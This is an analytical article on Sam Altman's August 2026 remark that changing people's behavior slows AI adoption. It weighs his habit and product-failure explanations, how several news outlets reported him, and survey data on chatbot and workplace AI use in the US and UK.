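# Sam Altman's August 2026 claim that changing people's behavior slows AI adoption, and the evidence for it

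## What Altman said on the podcast

Sam Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He was president of Y Combinator, which backs young startups, from 2014 to 2019, according to the speaker biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). On 23 August 2026, David Senra, a podcaster who interviews founders and chief executives, released a conversation with Altman titled "Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible", which runs for more than an hour.

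Much of the conversation concerned OpenAI's early years, its need for computing power and the dangers of AI. Near the start, the two men discussed why AI had disrupted the economy less than Altman expected. He said that changing people's behavior is "much harder than the tech nerds realize" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Gizmodo used the first remark as the subheading of *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time Before AI*.

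### From Shopify to Blockbuster

The subject came up through a prediction by Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce software company Shopify. Lütke had told Senra on an earlier episode that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs, meaning that a rival building with AI from scratch could take its customers. He said somebody was going to build that rival to Shopify, and he intended to be the one. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* recounts that Lütke rebuilds the product himself at night to find out what he would do if he were starting today.

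In 虎嗅's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation on the business site Huxiu, Altman places Lütke six to eight months ahead of other chief executives and praises him for writing software and testing models himself. On the date, though, Altman said, "I might disagree with him a little bit there." He thought many software businesses were up for grabs, but not every business. He said some might even gain from having nothing to do with AI, because people will want authentic experiences without technology and will care more about things like sports teams.

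He then described a forecast that he had gotten wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in 2023. "I thought very quickly after that there'd be much more disruption," he told Senra, as quoted more fully in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He had expected the software business to be open to challengers right away. It was not, and he now thinks he misjudged the speed.

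His explanation was that "the economy just has so much inertia". He said people carry on doing what they were doing, buy from the same company as before, and want to use their tools in the same way. Altman ran these habits together, but people can keep buying from the same company while changing how they work. A shopkeeper might stay with Shopify for ten years and use AI every day, which would be even easier if Shopify built AI into its software. The lack of upheaval after GPT-4 therefore mainly shows that established software companies kept their customers, and is weak evidence about how many people use AI.

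Altman said he was grateful for inertia, calling it "a positive in many ways" that would make the transition "smoother and slower". He returned to the idea later, when Senra raised the public's mistrust of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "some built-in inertia" and some skepticism of rapid change are probably a good feature of human society, one that helps in times of turmoil. By then the meaning of "inertia" had shifted from routine to distrust. Someone who avoids AI out of distrust has made a judgment, perhaps a sound one, which someone who keeps an old supplier out of routine may never have done.

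Senra described how Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the database company Oracle, once watched customers ignore software that solved a problem they had. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Altman responded with a story about Blockbuster, the video rental chain. He used to drive past one of its shops on his way to school, when Netflix was already sending out DVDs by post. "It was amazing to me that people still went to Blockbuster," he said, as quoted in TweakTown's *Sam Altman admits the AI boom hasn't had its 'iPhone moment' yet*. (TechSpot attributes the memory to Senra, with Altman agreeing; the other accounts attribute it to Altman.) The remark about tech nerds followed. The story is weak evidence. A DVD took days to arrive by post, but a shop could hand one over the same evening, so some of Blockbuster's customers had a good reason to go there.

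### Altman's inbox

Senra then asked whether Altman ever caught himself resisting his own products. Altman said the thing about himself that felt "most psychologically inconsistent" was that he had used computers the same way for 20 years.

OpenAI's Codex is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software itself. OpenAI built it for programming and later extended it to general computer work. Altman said that because he has Codex, he should no longer be copying text from one messaging app to another or scrolling through his inbox for the least painful message to open. He still does both, and said that on some level he thinks this kind of chore is "what it means to work".

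Altman does not believe he enjoys these chores. But he said that a faster method is available and "I still do it that way", which he described as his "revealed preference", as The AI Corner quotes him. Economists use that term for the preferences people show through their choices, whatever they say they prefer. In 虎嗅's translation, Altman says his behavior makes no sense unless some part of him secretly likes the old way or gets some satisfaction from it.

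This example supports the view that habit is the obstacle better than Blockbuster does. Altman keeps to the old way even though most of the usual reasons for not using an AI tool do not apply to him. He can afford Codex, no employer forbids him to use it, and few people can have a clearer idea of what it does.

Still, this is one man's account of his own mind. Altman's choice shows that something outweighs the time he would save, but not what. It could be habit, doubt that Codex would answer a message as he would, or the bother of explaining a job that takes thirty seconds by hand.

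Altman raised another possibility soon afterwards, saying he feels limited by "the amount of useful context AI has on me". He cannot read every post on Slack, OpenAI's workplace messaging system, or every customer's story of where ChatGPT helped or failed. He would like an agent that reads all of it and advises him when he has a decision to make. If Codex lacks that knowledge, it will handle some of his email worse than he does, and it is sensible for him to answer those messages himself.

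### Habit or product

Senra asked Altman what it would take for him to use his own products more fully. Altman said he did not know. He said the change was happening bit by bit, and perhaps that was the answer, since ingrained habits and ways of working change only gradually. OpenAI also needed to make better products so that the move came more naturally, he said. For now, people are "straddling these two worlds", the ordinary computer and the agent that can operate it for them, and don't know when to use each.

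Then he gave his verdict: "I think this is mostly a product failure."

He compared AI today to "smartphones before the iPhone". Around 2003 he owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, and he said most of the technology for the iPhone already existed by then. The missing pieces were multi-touch, which lets a screen respond to several fingers at once, and, more importantly, the product ideas that made the iPhone what it was. He said AI now has "all of the technological pieces" but has not had an iPhone moment that completely changes how a person uses a computer.

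Within a few minutes, Altman had blamed the slow pace on both people's habits and his industry's products. His two comparisons support different explanations. In the Blockbuster story, customers ignored a better service that was already on sale. If AI is similar, improvements to ChatGPT or Codex will not speed up adoption much for some years. In the iPhone story, people kept their old phones only until someone offered them something good enough. If AI is more like this, what looks like stubbornness in 2026 is a reasonable response to unfinished products.

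Habit and product design can both be partly right as explanations, because the stronger people's habits are, the better a new tool has to be before they switch. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If habit is the main obstacle, use should climb slowly as people get familiar with the tools, whereas if design is, use could jump within a year or two of the right release. By saying "mostly", Altman put more weight on design, which is easy to miss because his line about tech nerds is more quotable.

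He also named some design faults. OpenAI used to run ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface (which lets other companies build on its models) as separate products. The AI Corner reports that he now calls that arrangement confusing, and OpenAI has since merged ChatGPT with Codex. He regretted the name Codex too, because the product was never only a coding tool. An accountant might have passed over it because the name suggested a tool for programmers, which is a different obstacle from habit.

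Altman told Senra that most of his effort goes into research and computing power, though he would like to spend more time on products. He believes that if OpenAI makes smarter models and lets large numbers of people use them, everything else will follow. These priorities do not fit very well with his view that the technical pieces are all there and the product is missing.

A third explanation came up later, when Senra asked how everybody could use AI and also hate it. Altman answered in part that the field had not done "a very good job of explaining to people what the benefits are". He said some of the people building AI tell the public that it has a 25% chance of destroying the world, or that half of all jobs will go within a year. Such predictions could frighten people away from AI, whatever their habits and however good the product. But Altman offered this as a reason the public dislikes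 AI, and did not connect it to his failed forecast about software.

### What "slow" could mean

Altman did not say how far off his corrected timelines are, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thinks were wrong, as The Next Web pointed out. In explaining the delay, he gave no date except the 2023 arrival of GPT-4, and no figure for how many people use AI or how many he had expected to use it by now. He also did not say whether he meant consumers or companies.

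Altman was describing the pace of adoption, not of the technology itself. Elsewhere in the interview he said that the smartest models are about as smart as the smartest people and will soon be smarter. Two of his other remarks complicate the idea that adoption is slow. He said that ChatGPT had reached a billion users in under four years, according to *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview by the technology outlet Zimubang (字母榜). He also said, as TweakTown reported, that computing power is OpenAI's biggest bottleneck, which suggests that the company is not short of demand.

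These statements are compatible only if "slow" refers to something other than the number of users. People use "adoption" for several different measures, and a hypothetical building with 100 households illustrates the differences. Three years ago, four of the households cooked with an air fryer. Last year, the landlord gave air fryers to 40 households that had none. In the past month, 24 of those 40 used theirs, and six other households used one they had bought themselves.

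- The adoption rate is the share of people or businesses that use a technology at all within a stated period. Here it is 30 households in 100, or 30%, for the past month. Ask about the past year and the rate will probably be higher; ask about yesterday and it will be lower.
- Frequency of use is how often those who use the technology do so. Say that five of the 30 households fry something every day and the rest do it about once a week.
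- Depth of use is how much of the work people do with the technology, and how demanding the tasks are. Most of the 30 reheat frozen fries. Two cook whole dinners in the thing and have more or less given up their ovens.
- Take-up is the share of people given access to a tool who then use it. The landlord's gift had a take-up of 24 in 40, or 60%. The other 16 air fryers are in cupboards, and since they cost nothing, the purchase price cannot be why.
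- Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, in this building from four households to 30 in three years.

Somebody could truthfully report that air fryers have swept through the building, and somebody else that hardly anyone there has changed how they cook.

The figure of a billion ChatGPT users measures adoption. Altman's inbox illustrates depth of use, because he uses AI but still does a large and tedious part of his day's work without it. The customers who stayed with their old software suppliers after 2023 fit none of the five headings, because a supplier's market share doesn't measure anyone's use of AI. The shortage of computing power is also consistent with this picture, since a minority of people who hand long tasks to agents can use a great deal of it while most users occasionally ask a short question.

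Taken together, Altman's remarks best fit the reading that a great many people use AI but few have changed how they work, though he did not put it that way. "Timelines" could refer to how soon people start using AI or how soon they change how they work, but it would be wrong to take him to mean that few people have tried AI.

### Four claims to test

Altman made four testable claims: that AI is spreading more slowly than the industry forecast, that habit is a main cause, that better products would speed up adoption, and that the slowness makes the transition smoother. Some of these could be true even if others are false. Better products might speed up adoption even if habit matters little, and a slow transition might still be rough.

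Checking whether AI has fallen behind the forecasts requires a dated, measurable forecast and a record of what happened. Altman gave neither, only his memory of expecting trouble for software companies soon after GPT-4. A technology can miss an extravagant forecast and still spread faster than almost anything before it, so whether AI adoption is slower than expected and whether it is slow are separate questions. The answers may also differ by measure, with the adoption rate ahead of some predictions and depth of use far behind them.

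The claim about habit is the hardest of the four to define, because people tend to blame habit when they can't find another reason. If habit is a main cause, many people should still do a job the old way even though they have a tool, know what it does, are allowed to use it at work and would get a better or quicker result with it. Their use should rise when something breaks the routine, such as a new job or an employer who takes the old software away. Habit explains little if the holdouts instead have employers who forbid the tool, or tasks on which it makes too many mistakes. Altman's handling of his own email fits the first prediction only if Codex would handle the messages as well as he does, and his complaint about missing context gives some reason to doubt that.

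It is easier, in principle, to test whether better products would help. A study could take people with the same habits and the same underlying model, give some of them a new interface, and measure whether they use the model more often or for harder work. The model has to stay the same because Altman claims the technical pieces are already in place. If use goes up only when the model gets smarter, some of those pieces were missing and the comparison with the Treo fails. A rise in sign-ups alone would not be enough evidence, because Altman describes the iPhone moment as a complete change in how people deal with computers.

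"Smoother" is vague. It could mean that fewer people lose their jobs in the same year, that workers have more time to retrain, or that the public is less angry. Each would need its own evidence, ideally from otherwise similar places or occupations that adopted AI at different speeds. If AI is as useful as Altman believes, delay also deprives people of benefits they could have had sooner. He told Senra that he was grateful for the slower pace, but did not weigh that loss against it.

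## How news outlets reported it, and what Altman said before and after

Gizmodo published *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* on Monday 24 August 2026, the day after Senra released the episode. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) and reports by Windows Central and TweakTown followed on Tuesday. The Next Web published the fullest of the five accounts the same week. All five quoted Altman on the economy's inertia but paired this with different remarks, so their readers could form different views of who was to blame for the delay.

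| Outlet | What the headline picks out | Why adoption is slow, in its account | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | AI will take "a long time" to go mainstream | Habit and inertia, plus the industry's bad reputation | Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity"; protests and security fears |
| TechSpot | "Our old habits" are the cause of the delay | Habit, and the industry's failure to explain the benefits | A survey figure on chatbot use |
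| Windows Central | Altman was "wrong" and made AI seem "scary" | Inertia, with people to blame | OpenAI's spending and revenue |
| TweakTown | AI has had no "iPhone moment" | Mostly habit | A rival's forecast of job losses |
| The Next Web | AI has had no iPhone moment | Inertia and "mostly a product failure" | OpenAI's planned share listing; what Altman left unsaid |

### "A long time"

According to Gizmodo's headline, Altman admitted that AI will take a long time to go mainstream, but he gave no length of time. Gizmodo quotes him saying that inertia will make the transition "smoother and slower" and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Both remarks only compare the pace with an earlier, faster expectation, and something can take longer than expected without taking a long time. Gizmodo's reporter was more careful in the article, writing that AI will probably take longer than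 Altman and others expected to become as mainstream as Google's search engine or the iPhone.

The word "mainstream" is also Gizmodo's. By adoption rate, a chatbot with a billion users is already mainstream. The article goes on to say that Altman thinks most people are too set in their habits to switch quickly to "AI-native platforms" such as Codex. That claim is about agents, and it fits his remarks much better than the headline does.

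Gizmodo ended its quotation at the word "timelines", but TweakTown's fuller version continues with "even with this incredible technology". Without those words, readers could more easily think Altman had lost some faith in AI itself. Windows Central read him that way, reporting that he was "having doubts about the impact of large language models", the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. But in the passage it quotes, Altman says he was wrong "in terms of the speed".

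According to the same outlet's headline, Altman laments that he made the technology seem scary. But in the quoted passage he blames "a lot of the people building AI" for the frightening predictions, and includes himself only when he complains that the field has explained the benefits badly.

TechSpot's writer cited a survey in which almost 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, and guessed that this was much lower than Altman had expected. Altman didn't tell Senra what share of Americans he had expected to use them. TechSpot also compared the 49% with the number of people who use the internet every day, although the 49% is an adoption rate and not a measure of daily use. *Sam Altman on AI Transformation*, from it-daily, cites the same figure alongside the inertia remark and reports that the transition is lagging behind technology companies' original forecasts. The figure can't show such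 a lag unless someone had forecast how many people would use chatbots.

### Who brought up Blockbuster

TechSpot credits the Blockbuster memory to Senra, which is almost certainly wrong. TweakTown quotes the memory from Altman in the first person, and 虎嗅 prints it under Altman's name in its question-and-answer text. The AI Corner, whose writer watched the whole interview, credits Senra with the story about Larry Ellison's customers and Altman with the one about Blockbuster. TechSpot's writer may have confused the two stories. The writer may also have worked partly from Gizmodo's article, because both articles have the same cut and the same bracketed insertions in a long quotation about inertia.

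Altman came up with the example himself rather than going along with one from his host, Senra, so it is fair to treat it as part of his explanation. The example makes the customers look unreasonable.

### The missing "product failure"

A few minutes later, Altman gave a different explanation, saying, "I think this is mostly a product failure." The Next Web quotes the remark and comments that he blamed a single cause. Gizmodo and TweakTown leave it out. TechSpot's summary of his explanation includes only old habits and the industry's failure to explain what AI is good for.

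TweakTown's omission is the oddest, because its headline comes from the same part of the conversation. Its reporter quotes Altman on the missing iPhone moment, then writes that he mostly blamed people's habits and did not fault the technology. Altman does think the technical pieces are in place, but he distinguished the technology from the products companies make with it, and that sentence omits the products. TweakTown also reports that he described adoption as at the "Palm Pilot stage", while The Next Web and 虎嗅 report that he talked about a Palm Treo. The Treo was a phone, whereas the PalmPilot was an earlier pocket organizer that could not make calls.

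Altman's verdict was that his industry has not yet made something good enough, and The AI Corner understood him to include OpenAI in that. When a report leaves the verdict out, his remarks become a complaint about his customers. Windows Central wrote that he "effectively blamed those pesky humans" for not adopting ChatGPT, and TechSpot wrote that he seemed to blame people's stubbornness.

Readers who knew about the comparison and the verdict would also have found it harder to accept Altman's forecast of "a long time". He had his Treo only about four years before the iPhone went on sale in 2007, though he did not say how close AI is to a similar point.

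In their introduction, 虎嗅's editors write that the bottleneck is moving from the intelligence of the models to other things, including whether people change how they work and whether companies will hand their processes and data to agents. The point about companies deserves more attention than the English reports gave it, since a firm can refuse an agent access to its files for reasons unrelated to anyone's habits. The editors also suggest that Altman's trouble with his inbox may explain the AI productivity paradox (heavy spending on AI with little visible gain in output per worker) better than any economic statistic, but one person's experience with email can't explain a pattern across the economy.

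### The quarrel over cancer cures

Some of the reaction was to another part of the interview, in which Altman mocked people in the field who, as he put it, offer the public a cure for cancer and cheap goods in exchange for control over the future. According to The Next Web, Business Insider and SiliconANGLE both took this as an attack on Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic. The week before, Amodei had written on X that most people find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, and that actually curing it would win back trust.

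The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* then accused Altman of a U-turn. A year earlier he had written that "maybe" with 10 gigawatts of computing power, "AI can figure out how to cure cancer". The accusation is weak because he mocked asking people to give up power in return for cures, and had not withdrawn the hope of finding them. It also concerns what AI may be able to do, so it has no bearing on how fast people adopt it.

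Amodei's post has more to do with adoption. In it, he conceded that AI companies, including Anthropic, have not yet delivered on their promises. If he is right, some people are holding back because they have seen too little benefit so far. That explanation is closer to the product failure Altman described than to his Blockbuster story.

### A "camouflaged sales pitch"

After reporting Altman's remarks about inertia, Gizmodo's writer called them "a camouflaged sales pitch", citing "The Gentle Singularity", an essay Altman published in June 2025. As Gizmodo describes it, the essay argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would emerge slowly enough for humanity to get used to it, and that what now seems alien would come to seem mundane. On this view, the remarks about inertia offer the same reassurance, because Altman admits to a mistake about the date and leaves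 listeners assuming that everything else he predicted will come true.

This has some merit. Altman told Senra that the slower pace was good news, and in the same interview he predicted the greatest boom in small businesses ever seen. OpenAI also benefits from a calmer public as it prepares to sell shares. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer had just told staff the company would go public in 2027 or sooner.

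But OpenAI gains much more from investors who expect fast growth, and the remarks did not help with those investors. Windows Central, which is scathing about the company's finances, puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing power in 2026 at $50 billion, against revenue of roughly $25 billion, and its commitments through 2030 at close to $1 trillion. Slow adoption makes those bills harder to pay. An executive preparing a share offer would not normally volunteer that customers are slow to adopt the products and that the products are mostly to blame. Gizmodo's article left out the product failure, so its readers could not take this into account.

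Even that admission could be useful to OpenAI, which is planning its own device and so has a reason to say that AI still lacks its equivalent of the iPhone. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman said OpenAI would try to make "a new kind of computer" with an interface meant for AI. He said Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone, was perhaps the best person to bet on to do it.

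The charge is a plausible account of Altman's motives, but it is hard to prove. Even if it is true, Altman could be right that people are slow to change, and he was already saying so before the June filing.

### Whether he reversed himself

Altman has forecast both what AI will be able to do by a certain date and what people will do with it. He told Senra he had been wrong about how people would use AI, but he conceded no error about its capabilities.

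Altman's January 2025 essay "Reflections" contains a forecast about both capability and adoption. He wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". That would require agents good enough to do a job and companies that put them to work. By his later account, the year went roughly as he had hoped in one occupation. He told Cowen that the daily work of an average programmer in Silicon Valley would be "extremely different" at the end of 2025 from what it had been at the start. But he was describing how programmers worked, and he gave no figure for what their companies produced.

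Nearly all the dates in "The Gentle Singularity" are about capability. Altman expected systems that could arrive at new insights in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the physical world in 2027. Gizmodo's summary, in which superintelligence itself arrives slowly, does not quite fit that schedule. Altman expected fast change that would feel gentle to live through. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which says nearly 600,000 people had read the essay, took its thesis to be that AI is all upside. Neither description suggests that Altman was worried in 2025 that people would be slow to use AI.

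Altman gave his clearest forecast of adoption in the conversation with Cowen. He said that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week, and that a year later "maybe 30% of people will use ChatGPT that week". Unlike anything he told Senra, this forecast has a number, a date (October 2026) and a measure (the weekly adoption rate).

Altman's forecast was heading for a large miss. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so 30% would be nearly 2.5 billion. The AI Corner's article on the Senra interview gives OpenAI 900 million weekly users, or 11%. Even if all of the billion users Altman mentioned to Senra used ChatGPT every week, the share would be only about 12%. ChatGPT would have needed to gain about 1.5 billion weekly users between late August and mid-October. The forecast included a "maybe" and covered only ChatGPT, so people who chose a rival don't count toward it. Even so, "too ambitious"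 is plainly right here about the adoption rate, not just about how deeply people use AI. Neither Altman, in the Senra interview, nor any of the five news reports mentioned the forecast.

Altman also seemed relaxed about how deeply people would use AI. Cowen asked how a non-specialist would learn to use it much better at work. Altman recalled a boyhood job teaching older people to use Google, when he couldn't see what there was to teach. He thought ChatGPT had grown so fast partly because it was easy to learn, and said that people who start using it "find more and more sophisticated things to use it for". Teaching them was "not a top-of-mind problem for me", he said, because he trusted people to be creative and adopt new things "over some period of number of years". When Cowen said it seemed odd to have no theory of how everyone would learn, Altman said he might have a blind spot and promised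 to think about it.

Altman did change his mind on this point. In October 2025 he expected deeper use to follow more or less by itself once people had started using AI. By August 2026 he thought it required a better product, and he told Senra that changing behavior is much harder than the tech nerds realize.

But Altman did describe inertia earlier in the same conversation, when Cowen asked why OpenAI had not built an AI replacement for email and Slack for its own staff. Altman said they were very far from having one because nobody had tried, and that the models were not that far off. "People get stuck in their own ways of doing things," he said, and when a lot is going well it takes a great deal of energy to start something big and new. This is nearly the explanation he later gave Senra, but here he was talking about people at OpenAI. OpenAI also had a good reason not to have built one,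 since it was growing fast and had other things to do.

Cowen also said he had once expected billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI within a year, and now thought it would take two and a half years. He had perhaps become more pessimistic about the humans, but not about the AI. Altman agreed. He thought the AI could do it sooner than that, but that people trust other people more than they trust an AI, even when they shouldn't, and that society might take "much longer" to get comfortable. Altman distinguished what AI can do from how people use it as clearly here as in anything he said to Senra.

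### From overhang to inertia

Before August, he had also suggested improving the product as a remedy. In an interview transcribed by StationLM, apparently from early 2026, he said there was "such a capability overhang" that building better tools would be very important. A capability overhang is the gap between what AI models can do and what most users do with them.

By spring Altman sounded as if the gap would soon close. *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026) is the transcript of a talk with the chief executive of the payments company Stripe. Stripe held the talk at the end of April and posted it on 19 May. Altman described a "tidal wave" of new people coming to Codex and said the depth of their use had surprised him. OpenAI wanted Codex to handle all the work a person does at a computer. Outside programming it was "maybe like 10% of the way there", he said, but "I think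 we'll get good at it very fast." The 10% is his impression of how far the product had come, not a share of users or of working time.

In the same talk, Altman also said that many people had easily switched from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's, and that he expected AI to make switching easier still. Both remarks seem to conflict with his claim in the August interview that people keep buying from the same company. Perhaps programmers switch easily between coding tools, while businesses with years of records in one supplier's software do not. In that case, inertia depends on the product and the customer, and "the economy" is too broad a description of where it occurs.

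In the second remark, Altman told Collison that most people don't realize how much time they spend clicking between messaging apps and copying and pasting, and that handing such chores to an AI had made him enjoy his own work more. Four months later, he admitted to Senra that he was still doing those same chores by hand. The Collison transcript also attributes to the interviewer a remark that Codex is going to be "the primary interface to a computer for me", but the same speaker refers to "all of the things we put out" and then to ChatGPT, so it was evidently Altman. If so, he tried handing off the work, liked the result, announced the change and mostly went back to the old way. That is better evidence for the strength of habit than his account to Senra alone, because he already knew what he would gain.

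In July, Altman said that OpenAI had expected too little growth. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 reports his explanation of a strategic mistake. Early in 2025, OpenAI had worried that its revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying, so it started several consumer and media businesses in case it had spare capacity. Altman said this sounded absurd in hindsight, because the industry's revenue had grown more steeply than anyone expected. According to the newsletter Podcast Alpha (2026), he also said that month that OpenAI "badly undershot" on computing power because he "got psyched out by the financial markets".

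A month later Altman said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The statements are consistent if a minority of heavy users account for much of the spending, as they may for the computing power. They do rule out the simplest reading of the August remarks, that demand has disappointed AI companies. OpenAI had underestimated what its customers would pay for, and overestimated how many people would use its products and how soon they would disrupt the software business.

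### October 2026

Altman returned to the subject in a conversation with John Collison, who founded Stripe with his brother Patrick, published on 29 October as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Collison asked why it had taken so long to find some serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Altman said that the models were still getting better at finding flaws, and that "people just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there."

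The first of those is about capability and the second is about use, and he did not say how much of the delay each caused. He also did not blame habit. He said there is a lot of code on the internet, so the delay may be partly because the job is enormous and somebody has to decide to start it.

He also told Collison about a day when Codex stopped working inside OpenAI. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman said, but it had made him wonder what would happen if they couldn't. Codex is a recent product, and OpenAI's programmers already relied on it heavily. They build the tool and work among enthusiasts, so a typical office can't be expected to match them. But their experience shows that people can quickly give up a long-standing way of working when the replacement suits the job, as Altman's product explanation predicts.

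He also described children as changing fast. He talked about 8- and 10-year-olds who make a complete video game with AI and expect technology to work that way for the rest of their lives. This fits the habit explanation, because they have no old routine to give up.

A day later, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Gen Z Are Lame for Not Worshipping AI*, reported that Altman had criticized young jobseekers who were not embracing AI. This hardly counts as a reversal of his August remarks, because telling people how to find work is different from predicting what they will do. But it does not fit well with the habit explanation, since someone looking for a first job does not have the 20 years of doing email one way that Altman could blame for his own reluctance.

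## Surveys of people and businesses

Altman gave Senra no adoption figures, but polling companies, economists and statistical agencies have collected many. In American surveys from November 2025 to June 2026, adoption rates range from 17% to 78%. The lowest rate, from the Census Bureau, and the highest, from company executives, are both for firms. Surveys of individuals found rates of 39% to 62%.

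### People

TechSpot's figure of almost 49% matches a survey that the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization, conducted on 17–23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), published that June, reports that 49% of adults ever use AI chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in 2024. The survey covered 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

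Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) notes that the wording changed between the two surveys. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had ever used one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have counted as a user then, but should not count now. The share of current users has therefore probably risen by more than 16 points.

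About half of U.S. adults who use chatbots use them daily. In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of adults use chatbots at least once a day, 25% use them several times a week or less, and 51% do not use them. The 24% includes the 4% of adults who say they use chatbots "almost constantly."

Daily use of AI chatbots falls sharply after 50. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts it at 31% for people aged 18 to 29, 34% for those aged 30 to 49, 19% for those aged 50 to 64 and 7% for those 65 and older. The difference between the two youngest groups is small and could be due to chance. If long-standing routines were the only thing limiting use, people in their forties should use chatbots much less than people in their twenties, and Pew's figures show no sign of that.

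Gallup, another American polling company, asks employed adults how often they use AI in their role. The five possible answers range from "never" to "daily", according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Gallup's headline figure includes everyone who answers "a few times a year" or more, so it counts people who rarely use AI at work.

In the second quarter of 2026, that total was 52% of workers, as reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The quarter before, it was 50%, according to Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, from a sample of 23,717 employees. Combined with the older results in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, Gallup's figures give a three-year trend:

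| Use of AI at work (Gallup) | Q2 2023 | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 21% | 40% | 52% |
| At least a few times a week | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Daily | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track the use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, through the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then whether they use it outside the job. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that, by this definition, 61.8% of working-age adults used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024.

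Use at work is lower. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows that it rose from 33.3% of employed adults to 45.2% over the same period. The share who had used generative AI for work in the past week grew from 28.2% to 39.2%, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey.

These figures may be a little high. The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people that is not a random sample of the population, according to the appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The economists have the panel company target its invitations so that the sample resembles the country in age, education, income and other traits. But people who sign up to answer online surveys are presumably more comfortable with software than other people of the same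 age and income, and matching on those traits does not correct for that.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares the main American surveys and notes that Jonathan Hartley and colleagues report a recent fall in the use of generative AI for work, while Gallup and Bick's team both report a rise. A rise is more likely, because two large surveys found one and only one survey found a fall, but the growth in use at work is less certain than the growth in overall use.

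Adoption is lower in Europe than in the United States. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with around 36% of British workers. The rates in France, Germany and Italy were lower still.

### Businesses

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The question on AI covers use in the last two weeks, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms were using AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share for the second quarter of 2026 as a whole was just over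 21%, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

Census figures from before and after the survey changed its AI question in November 2025 are not directly comparable. The old question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", while the new one asks whether a business uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses ChatGPT to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question, because its product is bread, but it should answer yes to the new one.

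AI use appears to have doubled in six months, from about 9% in the middle of 2025 to 18% at the end of the year, but the survey's wording changed during that time. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the rate had grown by 68% in the year to September, before the change. At that pace, 9% in June would have become about 12% by December, so the other six points or so probably come from the new wording.

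The ONS found that 35% of British firms with ten or more employees reported using at least one AI technology in the second half of June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023. The rate was 28% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 49% among those with 250 or more. By industry, it ranged from 13% in construction to 58% in information and communication. Across firms of all sizes, ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) gives a rate of 25% in late December 2025, up 15 percentage points from September 2023.

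A separate government telephone survey found a similar level of AI use. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 3,503 UK businesses between January and April. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports that 32% of businesses used AI, up from 16% a year earlier.

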